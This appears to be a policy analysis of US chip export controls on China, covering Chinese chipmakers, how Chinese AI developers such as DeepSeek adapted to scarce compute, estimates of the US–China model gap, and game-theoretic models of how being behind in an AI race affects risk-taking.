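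But self-reliance was also an old policy, and Beijing has turned away better foreign products even when no foreign restrictions provoked it. In the early 2000s it refused to let Visa and Mastercard process payments inside China, although their networks were better than that of China's own UnionPay. It lost a case at the World Trade Organization in 2012 but didn't give Mastercard a licence until 2020. By then UnionPay was as good as its foreign competitors. Brookings, which draws the comparison, thinks Chinese officials accept somewhat weaker AI today in order to get excellent chips later.

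The payments case makes it likely that Beijing would have protected its chipmakers at some point anyway, but it doesn't explain why this happened in 2025. Before the controls, China provided 20–25% of Nvidia's revenue, and the government had allowed this for years while subsidising domestic chips. Huawei may not have had chips worth protecting until 2025, which would be partly a result of earlier restrictions. It seems likely that Beijing already wanted to close the market before the controls, and that the controls determined when it did so and made Chinese companies more willing to go along with it.

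McGuire offers a third explanation. He thinks Beijing turned down the H20 to get the United States to offer something better. That was a reasonable guess when Washington had just offered the H200. It looks weaker now that Beijing has kept out most H200s too, unless it was holding out for Nvidia's Blackwell chips.

Since the start of 2026, part of China's shortage of computing power has been its own government's choice. Chinese chipmakers will benefit mostly in the future, because Huawei already has more orders than it can fill. Paul Triolo, an analyst quoted by Brookings, says large purchases of the H200 could have made developers less keen to adapt their software to Chinese chips.

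### Studies of restricted firms

Several more studies examine Chinese firms on the Entity List, and they conflict even on whether listed firms spend more on research:

- *U.S.–China trade conflicts and R&D investment* covers manufacturers on the Chinese stock market and finds that research intensity rose by 16.58% in the year after a firm's listing, partly because of government subsidies. The effect was larger in state-owned firms.
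- *The Impact of U.S. Entity List on Enterprise Innovation in China* covers companies on the mainland exchanges from 2017 to 2022. Listing raised both research spending and patent applications, mostly in firms with strong competitors and high costs.
- Hayakawa and Yang (2025), in *Technology Sanction and Firm R&D*, matched listed firms with similar unlisted ones from 2015 to 2022 and found no increase in research spending or intensity.
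- Yu, Wang and Zhang, in *Research on the Influence of Export Control on Chinese Enterprise Innovation*, used data from 2010 to 2017. Listing harmed innovation at first, as firms got worse imports and lost business abroad, but in the long run it pushed them to do more of their own research.

Research intensity can mislead because it usually means research spending divided by sales. If a firm's sales fall by 14% and its research spending stays the same, its intensity rises by about 16%. Such a fall is plausible. Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa (2026), in *Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms*, followed Chinese firms from 2012 to 2024 and found that listing cut revenue by 58%, employment by 33% and total assets by 36%, but didn't make firms noticeably more likely to go bankrupt. They could not see whether listed firms had set up new companies to get around the rules, so some of the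 lost business may have moved elsewhere.

Cao and colleagues found that listing reduced patents overall, but less so among firms that already held many patents. Listed firms replaced some of their American research partners with inventors from places such as Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. Patenting also fell beyond the list, in fields that build on the restricted technologies.

*Sino-US S&T Frictions and Transnational Knowledge Flows* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used the patents that Chinese and American inventors filed in each other's countries between 2015 and 2020 as a sign of how knowledge was moving. It found no significant overall effect from the science and technology dispute, but a large fall in some fields, especially those that rely heavily on basic science.

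None of these studies directly tests the 2022 chip controls. Most of their data end in that year or earlier, and most of the firms don't make chips. The favourable result that Liu and colleagues found for the 2007 rule is also less certain than its size suggests. When they built the comparison group by a stricter method, which left far fewer firms, the increase in total patents was about as large but no longer statistically significant. They also say that nobody has yet shown whether the extra innovation lasted or made firms much more productive.

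Patents are in any case a rough measure of how well a chip industry is doing. Cao and colleagues point out that a listed firm may stop filing patents abroad because it has lost its customers there, even if its engineers are as inventive as ever. A rise in filings can also mislead. Chinese filings for chip patents went up by 42% at a time when the industry was losing companies, more than 22,000 of them since 2019, according to Tom's Hardware. Much of the knowledge needed to run a chip factory is also never patented. If SMIC's engineers found a way to get twice as many working chips from each wafer, they would double China's supply of those chips, and they would have strong reasons to keep the method secret.

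## How have Chinese AI developers responded to scarce chips?

Chinese chipmakers can't yet replace what Nvidia would have sold, so Chinese AI developers work with far less computing power than their American competitors. They have made models cheaper to train and run, released models for anyone to download, rented foreign chips abroad or obtained them despite the restrictions, and begun moving to Chinese chips. On the more careful measures, their best models are about six to nine months behind the best American ones, a smaller gap than their supply of chips would suggest. The gap is probably smaller more because they use foreign chips and learn from American models than because of anything they learned from working with fewer chips.

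### DeepSeek's cheaper models

In January 2025 Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value in one day after DeepSeek, then a little-known Chinese company, released a model that rivalled the best American ones. According to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*, DeepSeek claimed to have trained it for $6 million, when American companies were spending tens of millions. That figure covers only the final training run of V3, the model on which DeepSeek built its reasoning model R1, and leaves out earlier experiments. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026) points out that both models relied on Nvidia's H800, one of theiterations Nvidia made for China with slower links between chips.

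DeepSeek saved computing power partly with a design called a mixture of experts. An ordinary language model uses all its parameters, the numbers set during training, to process every fragment of text. A mixture of experts divides most of its parameters into groups, and a small part of the model picks a few groups to handle each fragment. DeepSeek's V3 model has 671 billion parameters but uses only about 37 billion at a time, so it does roughly as much arithmetic per fragment as an ordinary model an eighteenth of its size. The design doesn't save memory, because the chips still have to hold all 671 billion parameters.

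DeepSeek also used shorter numbers. A computer can store a number in 32 bits or round it to 16 or 8, and a chip can multiply more of the shorter numbers each second. *Whack-a-Chip* (Gupta, Walker and Reddie, 2024) reports that mixing 16-bit and 32-bit numbers can make training up to 2.5 times as fast as using 32 bits throughout. DeepSeek did much of V3's training in 8 bits. Rounding errors can build up over many operations, so engineers have to find out which steps can tolerate them.

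The best evidence that scarcity caused some of this focus on efficiency is that DeepSeek designed parts of its method around its chips' weaknesses. It arranged V3's training so that chips keep calculating while data travels between them, which helps most when the links are slow. But the two main techniques came from elsewhere. Mixtures of experts are decades old, and Google introduced the standard 16-bit format in 2019. Gupta and colleagues find that American university laboratories use similar techniques because they can't get many good chips either. In written testimony to a congressional committee, Kyle Chan attributes China's focus on efficiency to limited compute, limited capital and Beijing's priorities. Chinese developers would have had less money than their American rivals even under open trade, so they would probably have economised anyway.

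Jin and colleagues tested this more broadly by counting AI papers on saving compute, such as those on compressing models or training them more cheaply. They report that Chinese researchers shifted towards these subjects after October 2022. But the formula in their methods compares numbers of papers rather than shares of all AI papers, so the Chinese figure could rise just because Chinese researchers were publishing more AI papers overall.

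### Efficiency helps the rival too

Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that Chinese developers are adapting around limits on hardware, and gives DeepSeek as its example. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) takes the opposite view, that better algorithms multiply compute but can't substitute for it. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers and wants tighter controls, but its point holds as arithmetic. Let C be a developer's compute and A the efficiency of its methods. Its effective compute is then

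E = A × C

Suppose the leader has 16 units of compute and the laggard has one. If the laggard triples its efficiency and the leader doesn't, the leader's advantage falls from 16 times to about five times. Once the leader adopts the same methods, its advantage returns to 16 times.

A developer that is behind therefore gains on the leader only while its methods stay secret or hard to copy, and DeepSeek has published many of its methods. Such knowledge can spread quickly. According to Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's model for predicting protein shapes, within seven months of its release.

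The developer with more chips should also find more improvements. Zilan Qian says in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that compute shortages leave researchers in Chinese companies less free to try new ideas, which makes it harder for those companies to recruit people from the United States. One Chinese AI leader quoted in eWeek's *China's AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US* says his colleagues are expert at getting the most from a few GPUs but still lack "a risk-taking spirit to define the next paradigm".

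More efficient methods can speed up AI development without changing who is ahead. If a dangerous capability takes a fixed amount of effective compute, a published method that doubles efficiency brings it closer for both China and the United States. The restrictions have brought it closer for China only if the efficiency gains caused by scarcity outweigh the missing chips. If a developer has a third of the chips it would otherwise have had, its methods must be three times as efficient as they would otherwise have been to make up the difference. DeepSeek's record doesn't show a gain of that size from scarcity alone.

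### Giving the models away

Most leading Chinese developers have released the weights of some of their best models for anyone to download and run. This suits a company that is short of chips, because people who run a model on their own machines don't use the company's chips. Users may also improve the model. Jin and colleagues compared 189 official American and Chinese releases with 1,792 models that other people had derived from such releases. The best derived models repeatedly matched or beat the originals on standard tests, especially among small models. But a company earns little from a model it gives away. According to 80,000 Hours, China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do, which leaves them less to spend on chips.

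To see whether American policy had pushed Chinese developers towards open models, Jin and colleagues looked at activity on GitHub, a website where programmers share code, for five weeks on either side of four events:

- the CHIPS Act of 9 August 2022
- the first broad chip controls, on 7 October 2022
- the tighter controls of 17 October 2023
- the controls of 2 December 2024 on memory and chipmaking tools.

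The researchers counted "forks", the copies that users make of a project to work on themselves. They compared China with the United States to account for worldwide enthusiasm about language models, and compared language-model projects with other projects to account for anything that affected all Chinese programmers, such as a public holiday.

Around the four events, forks (copies) of language-model projects rose by 0.143 per project per week in the Chinese group and by 0.012 in the American group, a difference of about 13 forks a week for every hundred projects. The difference was largest around the events that directly restricted compute.

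The result fits the idea that restrictions encourage openness, but the design is too weak to establish it. Jin and colleagues did not know where the users were, so they assigned forks to countries by time of day, counting those up to hour 17 as Chinese and later ones as American. GitHub records times in UTC, so the "Chinese" group includes Europe's whole working day and the morning in New York. Other events may also have affected the results, such as DeepSeek's release of V3 on 26 December 2024, which came within five weeks of the last event and would have attracted programmers regardless of US policy. The CHIPS Act was also mainly a subsidy for American factories rather than a restriction.

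Forks are also an indirect measure of how open or capable China's AI is, since a programmer in Shanghai who copies Meta's Llama adds to the Chinese total without changing either. A rise over a few weeks can't show that companies changed their strategy. Jin and colleagues say only that the restrictions are "associated with" a more open Chinese ecosystem.

Even without the chip restrictions, Chinese policy and commercial interest would explain much of the openness. Jin and colleagues trace official support for open development to 2015. Graylin says that Alibaba released its Qwen models to bring customers to its cloud service, and that DeepSeek wanted to attract researchers. If the chip shortage were the main cause, Chinese developers should have become more open as it got worse. Jin and colleagues say that Moonshot and Z.ai (also known as Zhipu) did, but Anthropic reports that Chinese laboratories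 now seem to be keeping their best models to themselves. Researchers at American companies use Chinese open models in their published work, so the United States gets some of the benefit.

### Foreign chips and the November rule

Leading Chinese laboratories still rely on Nvidia hardware for their main models, especially in the early stages of training, according to a Wall Street Journal report carried by Hindustan Times. According to the same report, China has several large clusters of smuggled chips, including some Nvidia Blackwells, but industry insiders consider these far too few to meet demand.

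Rented chips have mattered more. Sigrid Wang of Hutong Research, a Chinese advisory firm, estimates in The Straits Times' *Jensen Huang is back* that overseas data centres supply about 30% of the AI computing power available to Chinese firms. Before the November rule, the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, expected this overseas supply to grow from the equivalent of about one million H100s at the end of 2026 to 2.8 million a year later. Many of the firms involved thought such rentals were legal, but the Bureau of Industry and Security now says its 2023 rule already prohibited them, according to the National Law Review.

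Chinese developers were already short of computing power before the rule of 16 November 2026. Moonshot stopped taking new subscribers soon after it released Kimi K3 in July, and in October it apologised for limiting usage. Engineers at DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba told the Wall Street Journal that research had repeatedly slowed over the past year, partly because they lacked computing power. In mid-November DeepSeek began limiting the length of documents its chatbot would read, because it was moving computing power to training.

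On 18 November Tencent's president, Martin Lau, told investors that the new rule "sets everyone back in China", according to Hürriyet Daily News, and that it would probably affect training times for the next versions of Tencent's models. The next day Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said the company might scale back its long-term target for data centres. Companies are reluctant to tell shareholders to expect less growth, which makes these statements more credible, although a foreign government is also convenient to blame for delays.

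The effects have begun to reach other firms too. Bankers paused work on a $480 million loan for Nvidia chips at a Malaysian data centre that would have served ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* cites a Reuters report that Zhipu has postponed releases and a Bloomberg report that data centres in the region now have spare capacity. Most of the loss may still lie ahead, because centres that already serve large Chinese clients have until about mid-February 2027 to obtain licences.

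Benjamin Ho, an analyst at the investment bank Maybank, expects Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu to cope best because they own data centres in China. Start-ups such as Moonshot and MiniMax would have to rent from these rivals.

### Moving to Huawei's chips

Lau also told investors that all Chinese developers would eventually have to rely on domestic chips. DeepSeek is the most closely watched test of whether they can. That may depend on whether the chips are used to train a new model or to serve a finished one to users.

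There is now fairly good evidence about serving models on Chinese chips. On 1 December 2026, DeepSeek released the code it uses to run its V4.1 Flash model on Huawei's Ascend 950DT, with measurements from real traffic. The Singaporean newspaper Zaobao reports in *DeepSeek公开华为晶片推理数据 国产算力商业化提速* that users typically waited 277 milliseconds for the first piece of an answer, compared with 205 on an unnamed competing chip. At the same prices, each Huawei chip generated about 37% as much revenue per hour as the competitor. DeepSeek did not say what either chip cost to buy and run, so outsiders cannot tell which is better value. The code also works on Nvidia's chips, which suggests that DeepSeek wants to keep using both.

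TecnoAndroid's *Huawei Ascend 950DT* explains why success in running models doesn't carry over to training them. A model writes an answer one fragment at a time, and its speed depends mostly on how fast the chip can fetch data from memory. The 950DT has half the memory speed of Nvidia's GB200. Training depends more on how fast the chip does arithmetic, and the 950DT is only about 17% as fast as the GB200 at that.

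Reports conflict on whether DeepSeek has begun training its next main model, V5, on Huawei's Ascend chips. The Wall Street Journal's sources say it has. Li (2026), in *DeepSeek V5 reportedly targets Huawei Ascend 950 training in 2027*, describes the training as a plan for 2027. TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans to train V5 model on Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) also calls it a plan, citing a Chinese newspaper's industry sources. DeepSeek may have begun with smaller runs and left the main one for 2027, but it has not confirmed either account.

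An earlier claim concerns training. James (2026), in *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model*, relays a statement from the Shenzhen government that a DeepSeek model was post-trained on 1,000 Ascend 910C chips. Post-training turns a model that only predicts text into one that follows instructions and solves problems. Qian cites an estimate that it will take up 55% of the computing power OpenAI and Anthropic use by late 2026, up from 5% in early 2024. But much of post-training consists of having the model write answers and then grading them, which suits Huawei's chips better than the earlier stage of training does.

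If V5 succeeds mainly on Huawei's chips, it will show that China can train a leading model without Nvidia, but not that the restrictions sped up its development, since DeepSeek might have trained an equally good model sooner on Nvidia's chips. Huawei would also need far more chips to supply the rest of the industry. Its large data centre in Inner Mongolia has about 7% of the computing power of the largest American one, according to an Epoch AI analysis cited by the Wall Street Journal, and buyers such as DeepSeek wait more than a year for the latest chips.

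### How far behind are Chinese models?

Estimates of the gap between the best American and Chinese models range from two to 14 months, largely because they measure different things. Epoch AI combines many tests into one index and calculates how long Chinese models take to match American ones. Since 2023 the delay has averaged seven months and varied between four and 14. According to NDTV, the UK government's AI Security Institute found that two leading Chinese models were four to seven months behind, but it tested only cyber skills. Tom's Hardware thinks the gap may now be growing to as much as nine months. Graylin gives the lowest estimate, two to three months, but doesn't explain how he measured it.

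Percentages can make the gap between American and Chinese models look tiny. Stanford University's 2026 AI Index put it at 2.7%, The Next Web (2026) reports. That figure is based on scores from Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and choose the better one. The American model scored 1,503 and the Chinese one 1,464. Arena scores have no natural zero, so a percentage difference between them means very little. On the usual formula for such scores, a 39-point lead means people prefer the American model's answer about 56% of the time.

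In October, Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap between DeepSeek's and Anthropic's models at 3%, according to Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%*. DeepSeek's model scored 81.1 on a set of tests called LiveBench, and Anthropic's scored 83.4. On a different index, from the firm Artificial Analysis, a newer Anthropic model scored 65 and the best Chinese model scored 47, which is 28% lower, according to Tom's Hardware. The size of the gap depends heavily on the tests used, and neither percentage measures how long China would take to catch up.

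The number of months by which Chinese models trail American ones depends on how the gap is measured. scaling01 explains in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that new models arrive only every few weeks or months, so there is rarely an American model with exactly the same score as a Chinese one. Suppose the best American model scores 50 in January and 60 in July, and a Chinese model scores 55 in October. The gap is nine months if measured from the January model and three months if measured from the July model. If American progress was steady between the two, it reached 55 in April, which makes the gap six months.

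Comparing release dates also understates how far Chinese models lag behind American ones. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* suggests adding about two months to Epoch's average lag, because American companies often use their best models internally for months before releasing them, while Chinese companies tend to release theirs quickly.

Chinese models trail American ones by seven to nine months, which is less than the difference in computing power would suggest. ChinaTalk reports IFP's estimate that the top American laboratories have about 16 times as much AI compute as the top Chinese ones, even counting what the Chinese laboratories rent abroad. Based on how models have improved with compute in the past, IFP calculates that this should give the Americans a lead of about 13 months. It thinks Chinese developers make up about half of that lead through distillation,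 or training a model on a stronger model's answers. IFP had little evidence for this estimate, so it could be well off. Anthropic has accused Alibaba of collecting 151 million exchanges with Claude models to use for distillation, but several Chinese laboratories deny that distillation explains their progress.

IFP's figures also allow a rough estimate of the November rule's possible effect. A 16-fold advantage is four doublings, each worth about three and a quarter months if they count equally. Losing 30% of their compute would set the Chinese laboratories back by about half a doubling, or a little under two months. The setback would be larger for a company that did its main training abroad, and smaller for one that could move the work home. American developers may widen the gap more than the rule does by protecting their models from distillation. Anthropic says early evidence suggests its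 new defences have cut the data available for distillation by 90–99%. If that lasts and other American companies achieve the same, Chinese developers could lose most of the six and a half months that IFP thinks distillation gives them.

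## When does being behind make a competitor take more risk?

A competitor that is behind has the most reason to take risks if it still has a fair chance of winning and thinks losing would be almost as bad as a disaster. Taking risks gains it nothing if it has no chance of winning, and it can be patient if it doesn't much mind losing.

These conclusions come from mathematical models of technology races, in which each competitor decides how careful to be based on what it expects its rivals to do. The models help identify what compute restrictions would have to change to make a lagging competitor take more or less risk, and restrictions may well change several of those things at once. The models don't measure how careful Chinese or American developers are.

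### When a wider gap is safer

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) introduced the model that many later ones are based on. In the model, several teams are trying to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, and chooses a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score finishes first. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

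A team's payoff is 1 if it wins without a disaster, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival wins without one. Enmity, e, is how bad the team thinks a rival's victory would be compared with a disaster. When e is 0, the team doesn't care who wins, and when e is 1, it thinks a rival's victory is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams that know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by a gap of Δ. If the leader chooses safety level s, the laggard can overtake it only by choosing a level just below s − Δ. Its payoff would then be about s − Δ, whereas letting the leader win gives it (1 − e)s. Overtaking therefore pays if

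s − Δ > (1 − e)s, which simplifies to s > Δ/e.

The leader can raise its safety level up to Δ/e without tempting the laggard to overtake. A lower level would only add to the leader's own risk of disaster, because it would win anyway. Since safety can't exceed 1, the leader's safety level is the smaller of 1 and Δ/e.

With enmity of 0.5, a gap of 0.1 gives a safety level of 0.1/0.5 = 0.2, so the chance of disaster is 80%. A gap of 0.4 gives a safety level of 0.8, so the chance of disaster is 20%. Once the gap reaches 0.5, the leader takes every precaution. A restriction that holds the laggard back would therefore make this race safer, if enmity stayed the same.

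A restriction might also increase enmity, since a state that loses access to chips may come to fear its rival's victory more. The restriction raises safety only if the gap grows by a larger proportion than enmity does. If both double, the safety level doesn't change. If the gap widens from 0.1 to 0.15 but enmity rises from 0.5 to 0.8, safety falls slightly, from 0.2 to 0.19.

Reducing enmity raises the leader's safety level just as well as widening the gap does. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds a promise by every team to give away part of its winnings. If the winner must give half to causes that all the teams value as highly as their own success, enmity of 0.5 has the same effect as enmity of 0.25 would without the promise. With a gap of 0.1, the leader's safety level then rises from 0.2 to 0.4, as it would if the gap had doubled.

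The gap is hard to measure in practice because capability and safety share a scale. A gap of 0.1 is the advantage a team would gain by giving up a tenth of complete safety, but nobody knows how long complete safety would take, or whether it is possible at all. Chinese models lag by about seven months on average. If complete safety would take 14 months of extra work, that lag is a gap of 0.5, and at enmity of 0.5 the leader can take every precaution. If it would take 70 months, the gap is 0.1 and the leader's safety level at the same enmity is only 0.2.

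In this model, the trailing team never gambles, but its readiness to do so forces the leader to cut corners, which causes all the danger. This happens because the model assumes that the team with the higher score always wins and that only the winner can cause a disaster. Both assumptions are doubtful for AI, where a developer in second place can still release something dangerous.

### Why a capable laggard may gamble

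The preliminary working paper *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) drops both assumptions. It mentions that year's American chip restrictions as one reason for asking what makes a technology race dangerous, although its model does not include a restriction.

Two states compete for a decisive military or political advantage. Each has a knowledge level of 1, 2 or 3, and in every period it has a fixed chance of moving up a level. A state at level 3 understands the technology well enough to use it safely. Below that level, a state can wait or deploy any version up to the limit of its knowledge. At level 2, for example, it can use either the most capable version it knows how to build or a weaker one that it understands better. The more capable version is more likely to win and more likely to cause a disaster.

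If both states deploy, the one with the more capable version gets the first chance to win or cause a disaster. The other gets a chance only if the first attempt fails harmlessly. The winner's payoff is 0, the loser's is −e, where e is enmity, and both get −1 if there is a disaster. Because e is below 1, even bitter rivals would rather lose than have a disaster.

Now put the leader at level 2 and the laggard at level 1. The laggard's only usable version is at the limit of its knowledge and therefore risky. If it waited and reached level 2, it could deploy an equally capable version more safely. But the leader might win in the meantime. Whether the laggard waits depends largely on its enmity multiplied by the chance that deploying its basic version would end the race, either in victory or in disaster:

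- When this product is small, neither state deploys anything until it can do so safely, and there is no risk.
- In a middle range, the laggard holds back. The race becomes more dangerous if it catches up, because both states then deploy versions they don't fully understand.
- When the product is large, the laggard gambles straight away. The race becomes safer if it catches up, because it can then compete with a version it understands better.

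Stafford and colleagues compare AI competition to a running race. Runners who are level have a fair chance of winning honestly, and those far behind give up. The runners tempted to cheat are those who could win only by taking a short cut. A leader facing such a rival may deploy early itself, partly to end the race before the rival causes a disaster.

The pattern holds only if the cautious way of deploying is quite safe, the risky way is moderately dangerous, and knowledge grows either slowly or quickly. The model can also have several equilibria (sets of choices that no competitor would want to change on its own). Stafford and colleagues examine the safest one, so real rivals might act less safely. But much the same pattern appears when the researchers add a third state or assume that no level of knowledge is completely safe.

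This explains why the two models' predictions differ when the gap is wide. In the 2013 model, a laggard can do harm only by winning, and it can win only by having the higher score. In the 2022 model, it can win from behind with some luck, and it can cause a disaster just by trying to win. The 2022 assumptions seem closer to AI, at least if the worry is a state rushing a poorly tested system into its armed forces. The 2013 assumptions fit better if one very powerful system would decide the whole contest.

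### The gamble in one step

A one-step simplification of the Stafford model brings out the laggard's choice more clearly. Suppose the laggard is sure to lose if it waits. If it gambles, it wins with probability p, causes a disaster with probability d, and otherwise loses just as it would have done anyway. Waiting gives it −e. Gambling gives it −d − (1 − p − d)e. Gambling is better if

−d − (1 − p − d)e > −e, which simplifies to e > d/(p + d).

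With a disaster risk of d = 0.2 and a chance of winning of p = 0.3, the laggard gambles if its enmity exceeds 0.2/0.5 = 0.4. If p is only 0.05, the threshold rises to 0.2/0.25 = 0.8. A laggard that is almost certain to lose either way would run a 20% risk of disaster for very little gain, so it gambles only if it hates losing nearly as much as it fears the disaster.

A restriction can affect both sides of this comparison. It may lower p, because the laggard has fewer chips to train and run its systems on, and this makes the gamble less attractive. But it may also make the gamble more attractive by raising enmity. The table shows invented cases, each with a 20% chance of disaster.

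| Situation | Chance of winning by gambling | Enmity above which the laggard gambles | Its enmity | Does it gamble? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open trade | 0.30 | 0.4 | 0.6 | Yes |
| Tight restriction, same enmity | 0.05 | 0.8 | 0.6 | No |
| Tight restriction, more enmity | 0.05 | 0.8 | 0.9 | Yes |
| Leaky restriction, same enmity | 0.20 | 0.5 | 0.6 | Yes |

Restrictions can also lead a laggard to gamble when it would otherwise have waited. A laggard with enmity of 0.35 would not gamble under open trade, where the threshold is 0.4. It would gamble if a leaky restriction raised its enmity to 0.55 while reducing its chance of winning only to 0.2. This is the simplest form of the critics' case, and it applies only when a restriction angers the laggard a good deal without weakening it much.

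The simplification assumes that a laggard can't win by waiting. Let r be the chance that a patient laggard wins safely. If r is smaller than p + d, the threshold becomes d/(p + d − r). With p = 0.3, d = 0.2 and r = 0.2, the laggard gambles only if its enmity exceeds about 0.67, compared with 0.4 when waiting offers no chance of winning. So a restriction could make gambling more attractive without raising enmity, if it greatly reduced the laggard's chance of catching up slowly but did less damage to its chance of winning through a hurried deployment. Chip restrictions could conceivably have this effect, because a state that can't train the next generation of models may still have enough computing power to deploy its current ones without much testing.

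The one-step threshold is fairly close to the full model's. In one of Stafford and colleagues' worked examples, enmity is 0.3 and the laggard's basic version has a 50% chance of ending the race on each try. The laggard gambles if the risk of disaster is below 15% in the one-step model, and below about 17% in the full model.

Because of that cut-off, safety research can raise the overall chance of disaster. If better engineering reduced the risk from 18% to 16%, the laggard would start deploying and the leader would switch to its most capable version. Stafford and colleagues find that this is less of a problem between bitter enemies, who are more likely to be using their most dangerous versions already, so making those versions safer is a clear gain.

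Stafford and colleagues are cautious about what governments should do with these results. In principle, outsiders could make a race safer either by helping the laggard catch up or by helping the leader get so far ahead that the laggard gives up. They think reducing enmity may work better than trying to adjust the gap. A related model, *The IAEA Solution*, looks at pacts between leader and laggard.

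### What rivals know about each other

A laggard can't decide whether a gamble is worthwhile unless it has some idea of how far behind it is. Armstrong and colleagues found, to their surprise, that knowing more can make a race more dangerous. Take two teams with enmity of 0.5, and draw their capabilities at random between 0 and 1. Their formulas give these average chances of disaster:

- zero if neither team knows any capability, including its own
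- 56% if each knows only its own
- 42% if each knows both.

A team that knows nothing about capabilities can't tell whether skipping a particular safety precaution would change the result, so it has little reason to skip any. When all teams know each other's capabilities, two that are close will both see that a small sacrifice of safety could decide the race. The 56% case arises because a team that knows it is weak, but not how weak its rival is, takes precautions only in proportion to its own capability.

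Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, extend this model by letting luck play a part. If k₁ and k₂ are the two states' capabilities after subtracting what they spend on safety, the first state wins with probability

exp(mk₁) / (exp(mk₁) + exp(mk₂)).

The number m measures decisiveness, or how reliably a small lead wins the race. With a lead of 0.2, a state has a 55% chance of winning if m is 1 and a 98% chance if m is 20. In most cases, more decisive races are more dangerous, because the same cut in safety raises a state's chance of winning by more.

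States that learn they are far apart in capability compete less, while those that learn they are close drastically cut their spending on safety. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that the first effect usually matters more, so a race is less risky when everyone's capability is public than when each state knows only its own. The exception is a highly decisive race, which they expect when a new technology is a further version of an existing one. Training a larger language model by known methods looks like such a case, so the exception could apply to AI, though a race to find a new method would be less predictable.

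A mistaken belief that one is behind can be as dangerous as an accurate one. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite Albert Einstein, who said in 1947 that he would have done nothing for the atomic bomb if he had known that Germany would fail to build one. The Americans were ahead but thought they might be behind, as they did again during the missile gap scare.

Chip restrictions could affect such beliefs in either direction. As long as China relies on imported chips, sales records give outsiders a rough idea of its computing power. Estimates become less reliable as China moves to domestic chips, and the figures for Huawei's output already conflict. A government that can't tell how many chips its rival has may assume the worst. If Emery-Xu and colleagues are right about races of moderate decisiveness, this loss of information is a drawback of restrictions even when they keep the rival behind.

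Emery-Xu and colleagues also consider races in which the loser, not only the winner, can cause a disaster. The more the loser affects safety relative to the winner, the more dangerous the race becomes. Safety is then partly a public good. Each state benefits from the other's precautions, so it has less reason to take its own.

### When compute costs more

None of these models contains compute as such. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, come closest to the question of restrictions, because their competitors have to buy it. Each competitor divides its compute between performance and safety. If it spends P on performance and S on safety, then

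performance = B × P^β

safety = A × S^α / performance^θ.

The constants A and B describe how productive the competitor is. The exponents α and β measure how fast safety and performance improve as the competitor devotes more compute to them, and θ measures how much harder safety becomes as systems grow more capable. Safety here means the odds of avoiding a disaster, so a value of 4 means 4-to-1 odds, or an 80% chance.

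Suppose compute becomes more expensive for everyone, and each competitor halves the amount it uses for both safety and performance. Having less compute for safety work multiplies safety by 0.5^α, but weaker systems are easier to make safe, so the net effect is to multiply safety by 0.5^(α − θβ). If α and β are both 0.5 and θ is 1.5, safety rises by 19%, and an 80% chance of avoiding disaster becomes about 83%. If θ is 0.5 instead, safety falls by 16% and the chance becomes 77%. In general, a higher price for everyone makes the race safer if θ is greater than α/β.

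Whether scarce compute is good for safety depends on how quickly safety gets harder as AI becomes more capable (θ). Jensen and colleagues cite limited evidence that safety, like performance, improves predictably with compute on some tests, but they have not measured θ. Someone who thinks highly capable systems will be extremely difficult to control should expect θ to be high, and so should view expensive compute more favourably.

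Restrictions, however, raise the price of compute for one side only. Jensen and colleagues study unequal prices mainly through subsidies, and solve their model by computer. A very large subsidy to a single competitor makes disaster very unlikely, because its rivals can no longer compete and it can use its cheap compute for safety. A small subsidy can make things worse by encouraging a close race. Their results suggest that raising the price of compute for one competitor can also improve safety, as long as θ is not too low, because that competitor then builds weaker systems.

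When one competitor is already more productive and θ is high, a subsidy does more good if it goes to that competitor than if it helps the other catch up. This supports defenders of restrictions, who want a long American lead. However, helping the more safety-conscious competitor usually makes the race safer if that competitor cares much more about safety than its rival, but often makes the race more dangerous if the difference is small. Favouring American developers because they are slightly more careful than Chinese ones could therefore make the race more dangerous.

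A price rise is also an imperfect stand-in for a ban. A buyer facing high prices can still get all the chips it is willing to pay for, but under a ban it can exceed the limit only through smuggling. Every loser in this model also gets a payoff of zero, regardless of why it lost, so a state that resents being shut out of the market behaves exactly like one that faces high prices for ordinary reasons.

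### Pausing and racing in the newest models

Most of the models published in 2026 are about when competitors would slow down or stop. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) considers a moratorium on superintelligence, with two states that each choose to pause or race. It assumes that pausing removes the danger and that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe if the racing state wins. The value of winning is set at 1, and the harm from a catastrophe, C, can be greater than that. If C = 3, for example, a catastrophe is three times as bad as winning safely is good.

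In a situation they call Subversion, the leader pauses while the laggard races. With a capability gap of 0.2, fairly little luck, and a contest in which the loser gets nothing, their formulas give the leader an 88% chance of winning if both states pause or both race. If only the laggard races, its chance of winning rises from 12% to 38%. The leader will still pause once C reaches about 1.4, but the laggard won't pause until C reaches about 3.6. Between those values only the laggard races, and the chance of catastrophe is just under 6% (38% of 15%), compared with 15% if both raced.

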